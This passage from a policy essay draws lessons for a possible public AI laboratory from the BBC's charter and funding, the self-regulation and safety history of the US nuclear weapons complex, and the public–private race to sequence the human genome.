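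One proposal would make users of Netflix and other streaming services pay the licence fee as well. The research firm Ampere Analysis estimates that this could raise another £1.6 billion a year (Priestley, 2026, *Adding streaming to the licence fee could give BBC additional £1.6 billion*). More than 600,000 people have signed a petition against the proposal. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that the government had not yet decided.

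The public consultation on the BBC's charter drew more than 110,000 responses, according to British Broadcasting Challenge's *BBC Charter Review*. The campaign group wants the BBC to be permanent and free from government influence. A charter without an end date would remove the need for renewal, which is when ministers have most power over the BBC, but it would also make a badly run BBC harder to reform.

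### Which safeguards held

| Safeguard | Where | What happened under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | Britain | It remains in force, but ministers can reopen the BBC's terms each time it expires |
| Earmarked fee | Britain | It kept the BBC out of annual budget votes, but ministers froze it and added new costs |
| Funding two years ahead | United States | Congress took the money back |
| Arm's-length board | Britain | It chose a new director general itself, amid accusations of bias against one of its members |
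| Outside regulator | Hungary | The ruling party filled it with its own nominees |
| Outside regulator | Poland | The ruling party gave its powers over appointments to a new body |
| Courts | United States | They ruled against the president's order but could not restore the funding |
| Courts | Poland | The government did not act on the ruling |
| Income from donors | United States | It replaced much of the lost money at some stations, at least for a year |

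Legal form explains little about which public broadcasters keep their independence. Britain's legal protection is weak, since the Crown grants the BBC's charter on ministers' advice and Parliament need not pass a law. Poland's protection was written into its constitution and still failed within months. The BBC has probably lasted because millions of people use it every week and British politicians have mostly accepted that they should not choose its editors. A parliamentary majority that no longer accepts this custom can change the board, the regulator and the budget together, as Fidesz did in Hungary.

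Outside regulation works best when the regulator is independent of the politicians who control the public body. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could keep TVA's reactors shut for years. Hungary's Media Council also had wide powers, but the governing party controlled it, so those powers made capture easier. Public and private AI developers alike would need a regulator that the government could not staff with allies, because governments can put pressure on private developers too.

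A public AI laboratory would start with fewer defenders than the BBC. Most voters would never use it, and they might not notice if a minister replaced its head of safety. The laboratory would also be harder to rescue with donations. Roughly $300,000 in extra gifts from members helped the Evansville station through the year, but a frontier developer spends billions on computing power, and only a government or a very rich investor could provide that much money.

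## The US nuclear weapons laboratories

The American nuclear weapons complex is the closest precedent for state ownership of a dangerous frontier technology. The federal government owns three weapons laboratories (Los Alamos and Sandia in New Mexico, and Livermore in California) and several plants that make, assemble and dismantle weapons. Contractors run these sites and employ almost everyone who works there. For example, the University of California ran Los Alamos from 1943 to 2006, and a subsidiary of the telephone company AT&T ran Sandia from 1949 to 1993.

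A law passed in 1946 made nuclear technology a government monopoly, so the laboratories had no private competitors whose behaviour they could improve. But they show how careful and open a public developer is when it leads its field. Lockwood doubts that a government could keep up with frontier AI companies. The weapons laboratories stayed at the frontier of their field for decades, helped by large budgets and a legal monopoly.

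### Promoter and regulator

A 1946 law created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency that took over the wartime laboratories. A second law in 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies and left the AEC with three jobs: building weapons, encouraging the new industry and protecting the public from radiation. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Our History*, the AEC tried to keep people safe without imposing rules that would slow the industry's growth. During the 1960s, a growing number of critics accused it of being too lenient about radiation limits, reactor safety and where companies could build plants.

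Supporters of public AI argue that a government that builds the technology will know enough to regulate it. The AEC had that knowledge but was slow to use it. In 1970 and 1971, small-scale tests at its Idaho site suggested that emergency cooling water might not reach an overheating reactor core, and the AEC did little to publicise the results. At public hearings that began in 1972, several experts from its own laboratories testified that its proposed cooling rules were too optimistic, and the AEC issued stricter rules at the end of 1973. Public research did make private reactors safer in this case, but only after critics had forced the evidence to public attention.

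Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) describes how the law split the AEC into the NRC, which took over regulating civilian reactors, and a research agency, which inherited the weapons sites and became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977.

The split removed the conflict of interest for commercial reactors but left it in place at the weapons sites. From 1975, private reactor owners and TVA had to satisfy an outside regulator, while the weapons sites remained under self-regulation, meaning that the body that ran them also set and enforced their safety rules. GAO's *Clear Strategy on External Regulation Needed for Worker and Nuclear Facility Safety* (1998) found that the Department of Energy was the only federal agency whose facilities were essentially exempt from both the NRC and the national regulator of workplace safety. *Overview of the Defense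 Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026) notes that the law still describes the Secretary of Energy as both "operator and regulator" of the weapons sites.

### Hanford and Rocky Flats

Hanford, in Washington state, made plutonium for weapons from 1944 until the late 1980s. In its first years it released roughly 700,000 curies of radioactive iodine into the air, compared with about 15 curies from the Three Mile Island accident. People living downwind did not find out until 1986, when the Department of Energy released 19,000 pages of documents under pressure from local journalists and campaigners. Hanford also left about 56 million gallons of radioactive waste in 177 underground tanks, dozens of which have leaked. The Spokesman-Review's *‘Highly disrespectful.’ White House to pick who will advise feds on Hanford* (2026) describes Hanford as the most contaminated site in the Western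 Hemisphere.

Some of the iodine came from a deliberate release in December 1949, three months after the United States detected the first Soviet nuclear test. Hanford processed fuel that had cooled for about 16 days, instead of the usual three months or so by then, because the military wanted to practise detecting the fumes from Soviet plutonium plants. The experiment released about 8,000 curies of iodine, and the government kept it secret for 36 years.

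The Rocky Flats plant near Denver, which made the plutonium cores of warheads, had serious fires in 1957 and 1969. After the second fire, Edward Martell, a chemist at a research centre in nearby Boulder, tested soil outside the plant and found plutonium. The AEC then acknowledged the contamination and explained that much of it came from leaking waste drums, which it had not told the public about.

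In June 1989 agents of the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the plant. Rockwell, the contractor that ran it, pleaded guilty in 1992 to ten environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million, less than the government had paid the company in bonuses for running the plant. Members of the grand jury had also wanted to charge individuals, including federal officials, but the prosecutors declined.

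The raid was possible only because the Department of Energy no longer regulated its own hazardous waste. In 1983 the department admitted that its Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee had lost or could not account for more than 2 million pounds of mercury. An environmental group sued, and in 1984 a court ruled that the department had to obey the same hazardous waste law as everyone else. GAO reports that the department and its predecessors had paid little attention to environmental damage until then.

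### Why production came first

Shareholder pressure to move quickly caused none of this harm. The government reimbursed its contractors' costs, so they gained little by skimping on safety equipment, unlike the private prison owner in the theory of Hart and colleagues, who keeps whatever he saves. But the government also paid bonuses and wanted warheads on schedule. GAO testimony summarised in LegiStorm's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1994) refers to many cases in which safety, health and the environment came second to weapons production, which department officials admitted. A public AI laboratory could face similar pressure if its government judged it mainly by whether it stayed ahead of China.

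Secrecy made the problem worse. An advisory committee appointed by the department concluded in 1995 that officials had used secrecy to deflect public scrutiny. The committee wrote that the contamination and the cost of the clean-up were clear evidence that "self-regulation has failed". Much of the secrecy was legitimate, since details of plutonium production would have helped the Soviet Union. But outsiders could not tell whether officials were keeping a particular secret to protect the country or to protect managers.

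Private ownership did not guarantee better results. A private company reprocessed nuclear fuel at West Valley, New York, from 1966 to 1972 under an AEC licence. It then gave up the business and left the waste to the state and federal governments, which are still paying for the clean-up.

Pressure to meet deadlines continued after the Cold War. In 2011, technicians at the Los Alamos plutonium facility placed eight plutonium rods side by side to photograph them, which could have started a chain reaction. Many of the laboratory's specialists in preventing such accidents had left by June 2013, when its director paused work at the facility. Some operations did not restart for more than three years.

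In February 2014 a drum of Los Alamos waste burst at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground repository in southern New Mexico. A mistake in the written instructions had led workers to pack the waste with organic cat litter instead of a mineral absorbent, and the mixture heated up until the lid gave way. About 20 workers received small doses of radiation, and the repository stopped accepting waste for almost three years. Los Alamos had been hurrying to meet a deadline, agreed with the state, for removing the waste from its site, and the removal was itself meant to improve safety.

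### The retreat from outside regulation

In 1993 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary announced that she would seek outside regulation of worker safety. In 1996 her department endorsed a plan to transfer regulation of nuclear safety to the NRC and of worker safety to the workplace regulator over ten years. It promised to submit the necessary legislation but never did. A new secretary, Federico Peña, replaced the plan with a two-year trial in which the NRC would only simulate regulation.

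The first three trial sites included no reactors, weapons plants or heavily contaminated facilities, although these were the reason for seeking outside regulation. The NRC estimated that regulating one of the sites, a research laboratory in Berkeley, would take about a fifth of one employee's time each year. When GAO published *Department of Energy* (1999), the trial was over and the department and the NRC disagreed about the costs and benefits of NRC regulation. The department still regulates the nuclear safety of its weapons sites.

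The department continued to regulate itself after concluding that it should not. A government that founded a public AI laboratory might also promise to add an independent regulator later. The history of the weapons sites suggests that it should create the regulator first, because an agency that already regulates itself can delay the change for decades.

### The Safety Board

Congress created one outside check, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, in 1988. The president nominates nuclear safety experts to its five seats, and its staff inspects the weapons sites. The Board can hold hearings, demand information and issue formal recommendations. The Secretary of Energy must answer a recommendation publicly but may reject it, and the Board cannot fine anyone or close a facility. It also does not oversee the safety of the weapons themselves.

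The Savannah River site in South Carolina shows how little power the Board has to compel action. In 2019 the Board recommended better protection for workers there against a large release of tritium, a radioactive gas used in warheads. The department rejected the recommendation. The Board then asked for an annual report on improvements, and the report due in April 2026 had not arrived by July.

Even so, an adviser with access can find problems early and tell the public about them. The Board had pressed Los Alamos for years about weaknesses in its plutonium facility, and *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty 2025) reports that it sent the department another review of that building in October 2025. The Board needs members and information to have this kind of influence, and it has lost much of both.

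The Board's inspector general reported in November 2025 that the Board's seats had not all been filled since before the COVID-19 pandemic (DNFSB Office of the Inspector General, 2025), so the neglect began before the current administration. In January 2025 the Board fell to two members, one short of a quorum. Patricia Lee became the only member when Thomas Summers finished his term that October (Nuclear News, *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum*, 2025). GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) explains that a 2020 law bars members from staying on after their terms in most cases. The Board also loses its power to issue formal recommendations after a year without a quorum, according to The Spokesman-Review. A president can therefore disable the Board by not nominating anyone.

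In July 2025 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2025) told Congress that the Department of Energy had not denied it any information in the previous six months. A year later the Board (2026) listed eight explicit denials of information and called its difficulties "the most significant in its history". The department had excluded the Board's staff from regular safety calls with the weapons sites and from meetings about planned experiments with plutonium in Nevada. It had also exempted two areas of the Pantex plant in Texas, which assembles warheads, from basic nuclear safety rules, and withheld the technical reviews behind that decision on the grounds that they were internal documents.

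The department's argument is partly legal. A memorandum of 10 March 2026 asserted that the secretary could refuse access to matters outside the Board's jurisdiction, and some officials claimed that they need not respond while the Board lacked a quorum. The Board oversees only defence nuclear facilities, so it has no claim to some documents. But as it pointed out in a letter of 29 April (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026)), the law grants access to whatever the Board considers necessary, and does not let the secretary overrule that judgement. The department tried something similar in 2018. Congress responded by clarifying the law in the Board's favour, according to the Los Alamos Study Group, a campaign group.

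The dispute has already stopped some safety work. In March the department paused its cooperation with a review of the electrical testers that workers at Pantex connect to nuclear explosives. A tester that sent the wrong current could be dangerous. The department is also increasing weapons production and rewriting its safety rules, including those on radiation. Critics in the Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026) compare this with the Cold War, when the government shielded the sites from oversight to maximise production. The dispute was still unresolved in late November, Neugeboren (2026) reports from Nevada in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*.

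The Safety Board is losing its influence more quietly than Hungary's Media Council did, through empty seats and unanswered letters.

### Safety engineering inside the weapons

The weapons have a much better safety record than the sites that made them. In most designs, a shell of ordinary high explosive surrounds a core containing plutonium. To produce a nuclear explosion, the shell has to go off with careful timing and squeeze the core evenly. A bullet or a plane crash would usually set off the shell at a single point. If a weapon is one-point safe, the uneven squeeze that follows produces practically no nuclear energy.

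In 1968 the government set numerical standards for this and two related requirements. The main public account of them is the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), written by the physicists Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, who are usually called the Drell panel.

| Event | Highest acceptable probability |
|---|---|
| Nuclear yield above 4 pounds of TNT after the explosive detonates at any one point | 1 in a million |
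| Premature nuclear detonation caused by faulty components, in normal conditions | 1 in a billion over a warhead's lifetime |
| Premature nuclear detonation caused by faulty components, in a fire, crash or other abnormal event | 1 in a million per accident |

If the United States had 20,000 warheads and each just met the one-in-a-billion limit, the chance that at least one would detonate prematurely in normal conditions during its lifetime would be about 1 in 50,000.

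One-point safety has to come from the shape and materials of the nuclear components, not from a removable device. Bombers crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968, and in both crashes the conventional explosive in some of the bombs went off. Plutonium spread over the surrounding land or ice, but there was no nuclear explosion.

The electrical system was a separate weakness. In 1961 a B-52 broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One of them went through most of its arming steps on the way down, and a Sandia engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe.

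In 1972, Sandia developed a design that puts the parts that detonate the weapon behind a barrier that keeps out stray electricity. Power can enter only through two switches called strong links. One closes when it receives a coded signal from the operator, and the other when it senses the motion of a real flight. The weapon also needs a third part, the weak link, to detonate. This part is designed to fail early in a fire, so it should disable the weapon before the heat can defeat the strong links.

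Tests gave engineers confidence that each strong link would fail to isolate the warhead in fewer than 1 in 1,000 accidents. If the two links fail independently, both fail in fewer than 1 in a million accidents, which meets the requirement. But if a tenth of the accidents that defeated the first link also defeated the second, both could fail in as many as 1 in 10,000. The two links respond to different signals to reduce this risk.

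Sandia also developed permissive action links, which are coded locks that prevent anyone without authorisation from using a weapon. President John F. Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in Europe in 1962. The Navy kept them off its submarine missiles throughout the Cold War, partly because it feared that a submarine might not receive the code. The officers in charge of a lock could undermine it. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, claimed that the Air Force set the launch codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until the 1970s. The Air Force has denied this.

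### Why the fixes took so long

| Year | Progress of the new electrical system |
|---|---|
| 1972 | Sandia develops it |
| 1974 | Warnings begin about older bombs and a missile called SRAM-A |
| 1977 | The first bomb with the system enters service |
| 1984 | The government begins modifying existing weapons |
| 1990 | About 52 per cent of the stockpile has the system |

The Drell panel called the system relatively simple and inexpensive, so cost does not explain why the government waited eleven or twelve years to start adding it to existing weapons.

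Robert Peurifoy and other Sandia engineers campaigned for the change from within, but the laboratories could only propose it. The armed forces set the requirements for a weapon, and the policy was "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements", which put safety second. Most members of the committees that reviewed a weapon's safety came from the armed forces, and the service that would use the weapon chaired them. An official in the relevant post at the Department of Energy might have argued for safety, but the post had no permanent holder for more than three years before October 1990.

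Improvements to old weapons competed with new weapons for funding, and the money usually went to the new ones. Officials also expected to retire the old weapons soon. When the replacements came late, the old weapons stayed in service without the new system.

Some safety improvements reduced military performance. Insensitive high explosive is much less likely to go off in a fire or crash, but it has only about two-thirds as much energy per pound as conventional explosive. A warhead that uses it has to be heavier, which reduces a missile's range or the number of warheads it can carry. Although the laboratories were publicly owned, in 1983 the government chose the more dangerous conventional explosive for the warhead of the Navy's new Trident II missile, and placed the warheads close to a rocket motor whose fuel could also detonate. AI developers face a similar choice when a precaution makes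 a model slower or less capable.

The SRAM-A missile is the clearest example of what openness can add. Bombers carried it while they waited near runways with crews ready to start the engines. In 1980 one of these bombers caught fire in North Dakota with the missiles aboard and burned for about three hours while the wind kept the flames away from the weapons. Internal warnings about the missile had continued for sixteen years by the time the danger became public in 1990. Within weeks, the Air Force took the missiles off the waiting bombers.

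No American nuclear weapon has ever produced an accidental nuclear explosion. Kidder, in *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, called the nuclear safety record perfect, though he worked at Livermore, one of the laboratories. The record is reassuring, but it does not establish how large the risk was, because a one-in-a-hundred chance of disaster would usually produce the same record. Around 1990, faster computers let designers simulate a detonation in three dimensions for the first time. The designers found that some warheads carried a greater risk of an unintended nuclear explosion than they had believed.

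According to the Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, most of the Drell panel's concerns had been dealt with by 1995, partly because the government retired older weapons. The end of the Cold War therefore explains some of this progress.

### Races between states

The United States began the Manhattan Project because scientists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In late 1944, an American intelligence mission found German documents showing that Germany was not close to completing one. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, then resigned because he no longer had a reason to work on the bomb, but almost everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the laboratory, after working faster than ever, tested its first bomb that July.

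The Soviet Union had started a small bomb programme during the war and made it a national priority after the bombing of Hiroshima. Its first bomb, tested in August 1949, copied the American plutonium design with the help of spies. President Harry Truman ordered work on a hydrogen bomb in January 1950, against the advice of the AEC's scientific advisers.

The Soviet programme was also publicly owned, and its safety record was worse. The Mayak plant in the Urals dumped radioactive waste into a river that villagers drank from. In 1957 a waste tank there exploded and contaminated thousands of square miles, which the Soviet government did not acknowledge until 1989. American secrecy was also bad, but journalists, courts and Congress eventually overcame it.

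These events partly fit the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Enmity between the two governments was high, and both accepted risks to their own citizens to avoid falling behind. But the model assumes that a team moves only as fast as its rivals force it to. The Manhattan Project sped up after its rival dropped out, because the country was still fighting Japan and the project already had a budget and a schedule. A public AI project that began as a response to a foreign competitor might be just as hard to slow down if the competitor turned out to be weaker than expected.

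### Two public laboratories

In 1952 the AEC opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore to compete with Los Alamos. The physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence had pushed for it, and Teller in particular thought Los Alamos was developing the hydrogen bomb too slowly. Los Alamos tested the first full-scale hydrogen device that November without help from Livermore, whose first two designs failed in 1953.

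Livermore then became known for smaller and lighter warheads. Its warhead for the Navy's Polaris submarine missile entered service in 1960, earlier than many experts had thought possible. But it was not reliably one-point safe, so the designers added a mechanical safety device. The device corroded, and by the mid-1960s engineers feared that most of the warheads of one version would not work at all. This helps explain the 1968 rule that one-point safety must not depend on a device.

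So rivalry between two public bodies did speed up their work, and the speed led to some carelessness. The Drell panel catalogued the results but still wanted to keep two fully independent and competing design teams, because a nuclear explosion is so complicated that a single group can easily miss an error in its own calculations. The panel proposed a "red team" to look for faults in every weapon, with each laboratory chairing the review of the other's designs. If a red team and the designers could not agree, the red team could take the dispute as far as the secretaries of defence and energy. Those who thought the weapon was safe would bear the burden of proof.

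The panel also wanted the laboratories to compete to design the safest warhead physically possible, with the military deciding afterwards whether it could accept the loss of performance. This would have been a change from the Cold War, when the laboratories won contests largely by offering more explosive power for less weight.

Reviews between the laboratories became more important after the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, because designers could no longer check their work with a test explosion. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) found that these reviews were healthy on the whole and that having independent teams work on the same problem increased confidence in the safety and reliability of the weapons.

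It also found that rivalry could hinder review. A design contest in the 2000s for a more reliable warhead produced innovative ideas, but the organisers did not let either team's experts criticise the other's design before the final presentations. The contest left deep resentment at the laboratories. The National Academies recommended that in future contests the government publish its selection criteria before work starts and let the rival experts review each other's designs before anyone presents them to the customer.

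Los Alamos and Livermore can examine each other's most secret designs because they have the same owner, which can order them to cooperate and has no reason to fear that one will take the other's customers. Private AI developers have good commercial reasons to refuse such access. Adding a public laboratory to the market would not change that, because a private company would be no more willing to show its unreleased models to a government competitor than to a private one.

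## The Human Genome Project and Celera

The nuclear weapons laboratories had no private competitors, but the Human Genome Project gained one partway through. The project began in 1990 and aimed to determine the order of the roughly 3 billion chemical units, called bases, in human DNA by 2005. Two American agencies, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy, founded it, and laboratories in Britain, France, Germany, Japan and eventually China took part. The NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, together paid for 90 per cent of the human sequencing, so it was not purely a government project.

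In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and his backers formed Celera Genomics to sequence the whole genome within three years and sell access to the results. The public project responded by speeding up. Celera never became as open as its public rival, but free public data limited how long Celera could charge for its own.

### The Bermuda Principles

The public project's openness policy dates from February 1996, when about 50 scientists and officials met in Bermuda. Their laboratories still had 99 per cent of the genome to sequence. John Sulston, who ran the Wellcome Trust's sequencing centre, and Robert Waterston of Washington University in St Louis proposed that laboratories automatically put every assembled stretch of DNA longer than 1,000 bases online, preferably every day. The American agencies had previously allowed laboratories six months to release their data.

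*The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the daily sharing of DNA sequences to research on a nematode worm, where it helped laboratories check their work and avoid sequencing the same DNA twice. Daily sharing also made it harder to patent genes of unknown function, because a patent office does not treat a published sequence as new.

Some opponents worried about data quality. Maynard Olson, a geneticist who favoured open data, boycotted the meeting and later said that laboratories needed more than 24 hours to find out whether a machine was running properly. Venter and his colleague Mark Adams also opposed a general rule of nightly release, because the data would go out before anyone had reviewed it.

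Public bodies were not automatically open. In 1991 the NIH applied for patents on gene fragments that Venter and Adams had found there, and it did not abandon the effort until 1994. The German research ministry let a group of drug companies see data before anyone else. In 1997 the American agencies warned the ministry that this policy would put Germany outside the project, and by 1998 the ministry had exempted its sequencing laboratories from it. The Wellcome Trust and the NIH made rapid release a condition of their grants, but in 1997 some laboratories still released data only every three months because of technical problems.

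The laboratories also had to declare which parts of the genome they would sequence. From 1997 they could claim only about three times as much as they had released the year before. An official at the Department of Energy called the pressure to keep up "punishment by public humiliation". This was a form of yardstick competition. It worked because the funders could compare the laboratories' output and stop funding those that fell behind, a power they did not have over a private company.

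A private company could also have reasons to pay for openness. In 1994 the drug company Merck feared that other firms' broad gene patents would obstruct its research, so it paid Waterston's laboratory to publish gene fragments within 48 hours. By August 1995 the laboratory had released about 163,000 sequences.

### Celera's entry and the new deadlines

Within months of Celera's announcement, the public project set 2003 as its new target for the finished sequence and promised a rough draft before then. In February 1999, with less than 15 per cent of the genome sequenced, Francis Collins, who led the project at the NIH, proposed bringing the draft forward by 18 months to the spring of 2000.

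Collins, Morgan and Patrinos recall in *The Human Genome Project* that this meant raising output about tenfold in a few months. Earlier attempts to raise it more than two- or threefold in a year had nearly always failed. New sequencing machines worked poorly at first, but by January 2000 the laboratories together were sequencing 1,000 bases a second.

The two sides tried several times to combine their efforts. In 1998 the Department of Energy considered its own collaboration with Celera, but the plan collapsed when the Wellcome Trust found out. Aristides Patrinos, who led the department's part of the project, eventually negotiated a truce. Both sides announced their results at the White House on 26 June 2000 and published separate papers in February 2001. Celera then stopped sequencing the human genome. The public laboratories continued and announced in April 2003 that they had finished,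 more than two years early and under budget.

Williams (2010) notes in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* that many observers attribute the faster schedule to Celera's entry. Collins and his co-authors, who managed the public project, acknowledge that Celera raised the prospect of a genome available only to subscribers, but they point out that the heads of some large laboratories had wanted to go much faster since the mid-1990s. By 1999 the necessary machines and software also existed. The timing suggests that Celera brought forward the decision to speed up, but nobody can say how much of the two-year gain was due to competition.

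Celera therefore influenced the Human Genome Project more than the project influenced Celera, which is the opposite of what supporters of public AI hope for. The project sped up, as the race model of Armstrong and colleagues would predict when a new competitor threatens the leader.

The new deadline also changed what the public laboratories produced. They had been working towards a nearly perfect sequence, but the draft they published in 2001 contained about 90 per cent of the gene-rich part of the genome, in roughly 150,000 pieces. *On the sequencing and assembly of the human genome*, a reply to Celera's critics by Myers, Sutton and colleagues, estimated that the public draft had a mistake in the order of its pieces every 70,000 bases. All five authors worked at Celera, so they had an interest in finding faults.

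Philip Green, a genome scientist at the University of Washington, rejected the common view that competition had been good for the project. He thought it encouraged shortcuts that might compromise the final result, as Maher reports in *Public-Private Genome Debate Resurfaces*. The New York Times, however, called the competition "enormously beneficial overall", according to California Healthline's *Human Genome Rivalry Stirs Among Public, Private Teams*.

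The finished sequence of 2003 suggests that the shortcuts did little lasting damage. It covered about 98 per cent of the gene-containing part of the genome, with no more than one error in 10,000 bases. The public laboratories had agreed on that accuracy standard in 1997, before Celera existed, and their funders kept paying until the laboratories met it. The draft had let scientists start looking for disease genes earlier.

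### What Celera released

Venter said that Celera would publish its data every three months. Public scientists objected that this broke the Bermuda Principles. According to *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity*, he replied that a company did not have to release anything, and that quarterly was closer to nightly than to never. He at least had to defend his policy against the public standard, but nothing in that standard could force him to keep his promise. As far as Williams could establish, a few early subscribers received updates in 1999 and 2000, and Celera first released most of its data with its 2001 paper.

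Anyone could then look at the sequence on Celera's website or order it on a free DVD, after agreeing not to sell or redistribute it. Academic scientists could use it in non-commercial research and publish their findings. Companies that wanted to develop products from it had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for full access to Celera's database, while universities and non-profits paid between $7,500 and $15,000 per laboratory.

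The public project limited how much of this information Celera could keep exclusive. Williams counts 27,882 known human genes, of which 1,682, or about 6 per cent, were in Celera's 2001 draft but not yet in the public data. The public laboratories resequenced 1,047 of those in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, after which anyone could use them all freely.

Venter said that large drug companies had subscribed to Celera's data, even though they expected it to be free in about two years, because they did not want to wait. Celera was therefore selling a head start, and it had to find other sources of income as that head start ran out. It eventually became a healthcare company that developed gene-based technologies.

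This is good evidence that a public supplier can weaken a private firm's control over information. Scientists gained access because the public project produced the same information and gave it away. Competition from the project did not lead Celera to adopt the Bermuda Principles.

### Research on the genes Celera held

Williams tested whether Celera's temporary restrictions affected later research. Her simplest comparison was between the genes Celera held and 2,851 others that the public project sequenced in 2001. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene and 2.1 on each of the others. About 3.0 per cent of the Celera genes had led to a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4 per cent of the others.

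That comparison exaggerates the effect of the restrictions, because some public laboratories had started with genes already linked to diseases, leaving Celera with less promising ones. When Williams controlled for how much scientists had published on each gene before 2001, the difference in later papers fell from 0.88 to 0.33 per gene.

She then followed each gene over time. Publications rose in the first year after a Celera gene became freely available and stayed at the higher level. The restrictions were associated with 0.11 fewer papers per gene each year, compared with an average of 0.24 for all genes. This method is more convincing because it compares each gene with itself, so fixed differences in medical promise between genes cannot explain the result.

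Williams also compared the Celera genes that became free in 2002 with those that became free in 2003. Earlier publications did not predict which group a gene would fall into. Scientists soon published on both groups at a similar rate, but they still knew less about the traits and diseases linked to the genes Celera had held longer. The results were consistent with each extra year of restriction causing the permanent loss of a year of research.

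Williams estimates that Celera's restrictions reduced research and product development by about 20 to 30 per cent overall, although her individual estimates range from roughly 12 to 66 per cent, depending on the measure and method. The terms could deter both academics and companies, even though the restrictions were short and academics could use the data without charge. One scientist told Williams that she was unsure whether the terms allowed her to share data with her own graduate students. A company that wanted a licence had to describe its idea to Celera, which might then develop a similar product.

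Total research may have fallen by less than these figures, because scientists who avoided Celera's genes may have worked on other genes instead. Williams also compares the restrictions with a scenario in which Celera sequenced the same genes and released them freely. She does not estimate what would have happened without Celera, when those genes might have remained unsequenced until the public laboratories reached them. If Celera's entry sped up the sequencing of the whole genome, it could have been good for research despite the restrictions.

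The results do show that the public laboratories did not waste money by resequencing genes that Celera had already sequenced. The public version was more useful because scientists and companies could use it without permission. An AI company's terms of access might similarly deter outside safety researchers, even if the company allows academic use. But evidence about genes cannot show how large that effect would be.

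### How much Celera relied on public data

Sequencing machines could read only a few hundred bases at a time, so both sides broke DNA into random, overlapping fragments, read them, and used a computer to fit them together. Human DNA contains many repeated sequences, so the computer could easily join the wrong fragments. The public laboratories reduced this risk by first dividing the genome into sections of about 170,000 bases whose positions they knew, and assembling each section separately. Celera planned to break up the whole genome at once, which saved preparation but made large errors more likely.

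Celera used the public project's data as well as its own in the genome it published. *The sequence of the human genome*, the company's 2001 paper by Venter and colleagues, explains that Celera cut the public data into 550-base segments and combined them with its own fragments.

In March 2002, three leaders of the public project, Waterston, Lander and Sulston, attacked this procedure in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. *On the sequencing of the human genome* argued that Celera had produced neither an independent genome nor a fair test of its method. Random fragments leave gaps, but Celera had cut the public data into evenly spaced segments, each overlapping the next by half, so a computer could put much of the public sequence back together. The paper also pointed out that Celera had used the public project's maps to place its pieces on the chromosomes.

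Myers and colleagues replied that Celera had cut up 677,708 separate public pieces, not an assembled genome. They wrote that Celera had put the pieces in order using its own 27 million paired readings, each pair taken from the two ends of one fragment. Both sides ran simulations to support their case. In the table, a larger number means the computer rebuilt longer stretches of DNA.

| Simulation by | DNA segments used | Half the result was in pieces of at least |
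|---|---|---|
| Waterston and colleagues | Chromosome 22, cut evenly, covered twice | 421,000 bases |
| Waterston and colleagues | Chromosome 22, cut at random, covered twice | About 2,000 bases |
| Waterston and colleagues | Chromosome 22, cut at random, covered five times | 11,000 bases |
| Myers and colleagues | Chromosome 22, cut evenly, exact matches only | 2,488,500 bases |
| Myers and colleagues | The same, but allowing imperfect matches | 256,000 bases |
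| Myers and colleagues | Chromosome 22 among all the public data | 20,400 bases |
| Myers and colleagues | All the public data | 6,800 bases |

Waterston and colleagues were right that cutting the sequence at regular intervals preserves information that random cutting destroys. But they used a finished chromosome that makes up about 1 per cent of the genome, whereas most of the public data Celera had used were unfinished and contained errors. The later simulations are closer to Celera's task and suggest that the public segments would not have reassembled automatically. However, Myers and colleagues did not answer the point about the maps.

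The Sanger Institute, formerly Sulston's laboratory, claimed in its *Comparison of draft human sequence versions from the public and private domain* that most of the data in Celera's assemblies came from the public project. Whether this is true depends on whether one counts the public data before or after Celera cut them up. The public data covered the genome 7.5 times before and 2.9 times after, while Celera's own fragments covered it 5.1 times.

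*Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison of human genome assemblies* (Istrail et al., 2004) presented a genome that Celera's scientists had assembled from the company's data alone. Waterston told *Genome Biology* (2004) that it would be good to have a second human sequence to compare with the public one. The 2004 assembly supports Celera's claim that its method could work without the public sequence, but it does not establish that the company could have published an equally good genome in 2001 without public help.

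### An open project also supplies its rivals

Neither side denied that Celera had taken the public project's data for free and used them in a product it sold. Waterston and colleagues even saw this as proof that the Bermuda Principles worked, and concluded that "when speed truly matters, openness is the answer," because public data had helped Celera publish a genome sooner.

Celera could download the public data every night, but its terms did not let public laboratories add its sequence to their free databases. Celera also benefited from earlier public research, since the NIH and the Department of Energy had helped pay to develop the type of sequencing machine that both sides used.

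A public AI laboratory that published its models, data and methods would help private developers in the same way. Whether this made AI safer would depend on what the laboratory published. A better test for deception would make it easier for every developer to be careful, but a cheaper way to train powerful models would help them all reach dangerous capabilities sooner. The laboratory could therefore publish its safety tests and keep some of its training methods secret.

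It could also require anyone who used its work to share their improvements. The Bermuda Principles did not, because they were meant to put the sequence in the public domain without conditions. Such a requirement might have persuaded Celera to share more, or led it to collect more of its own data.

### Limits of the comparison

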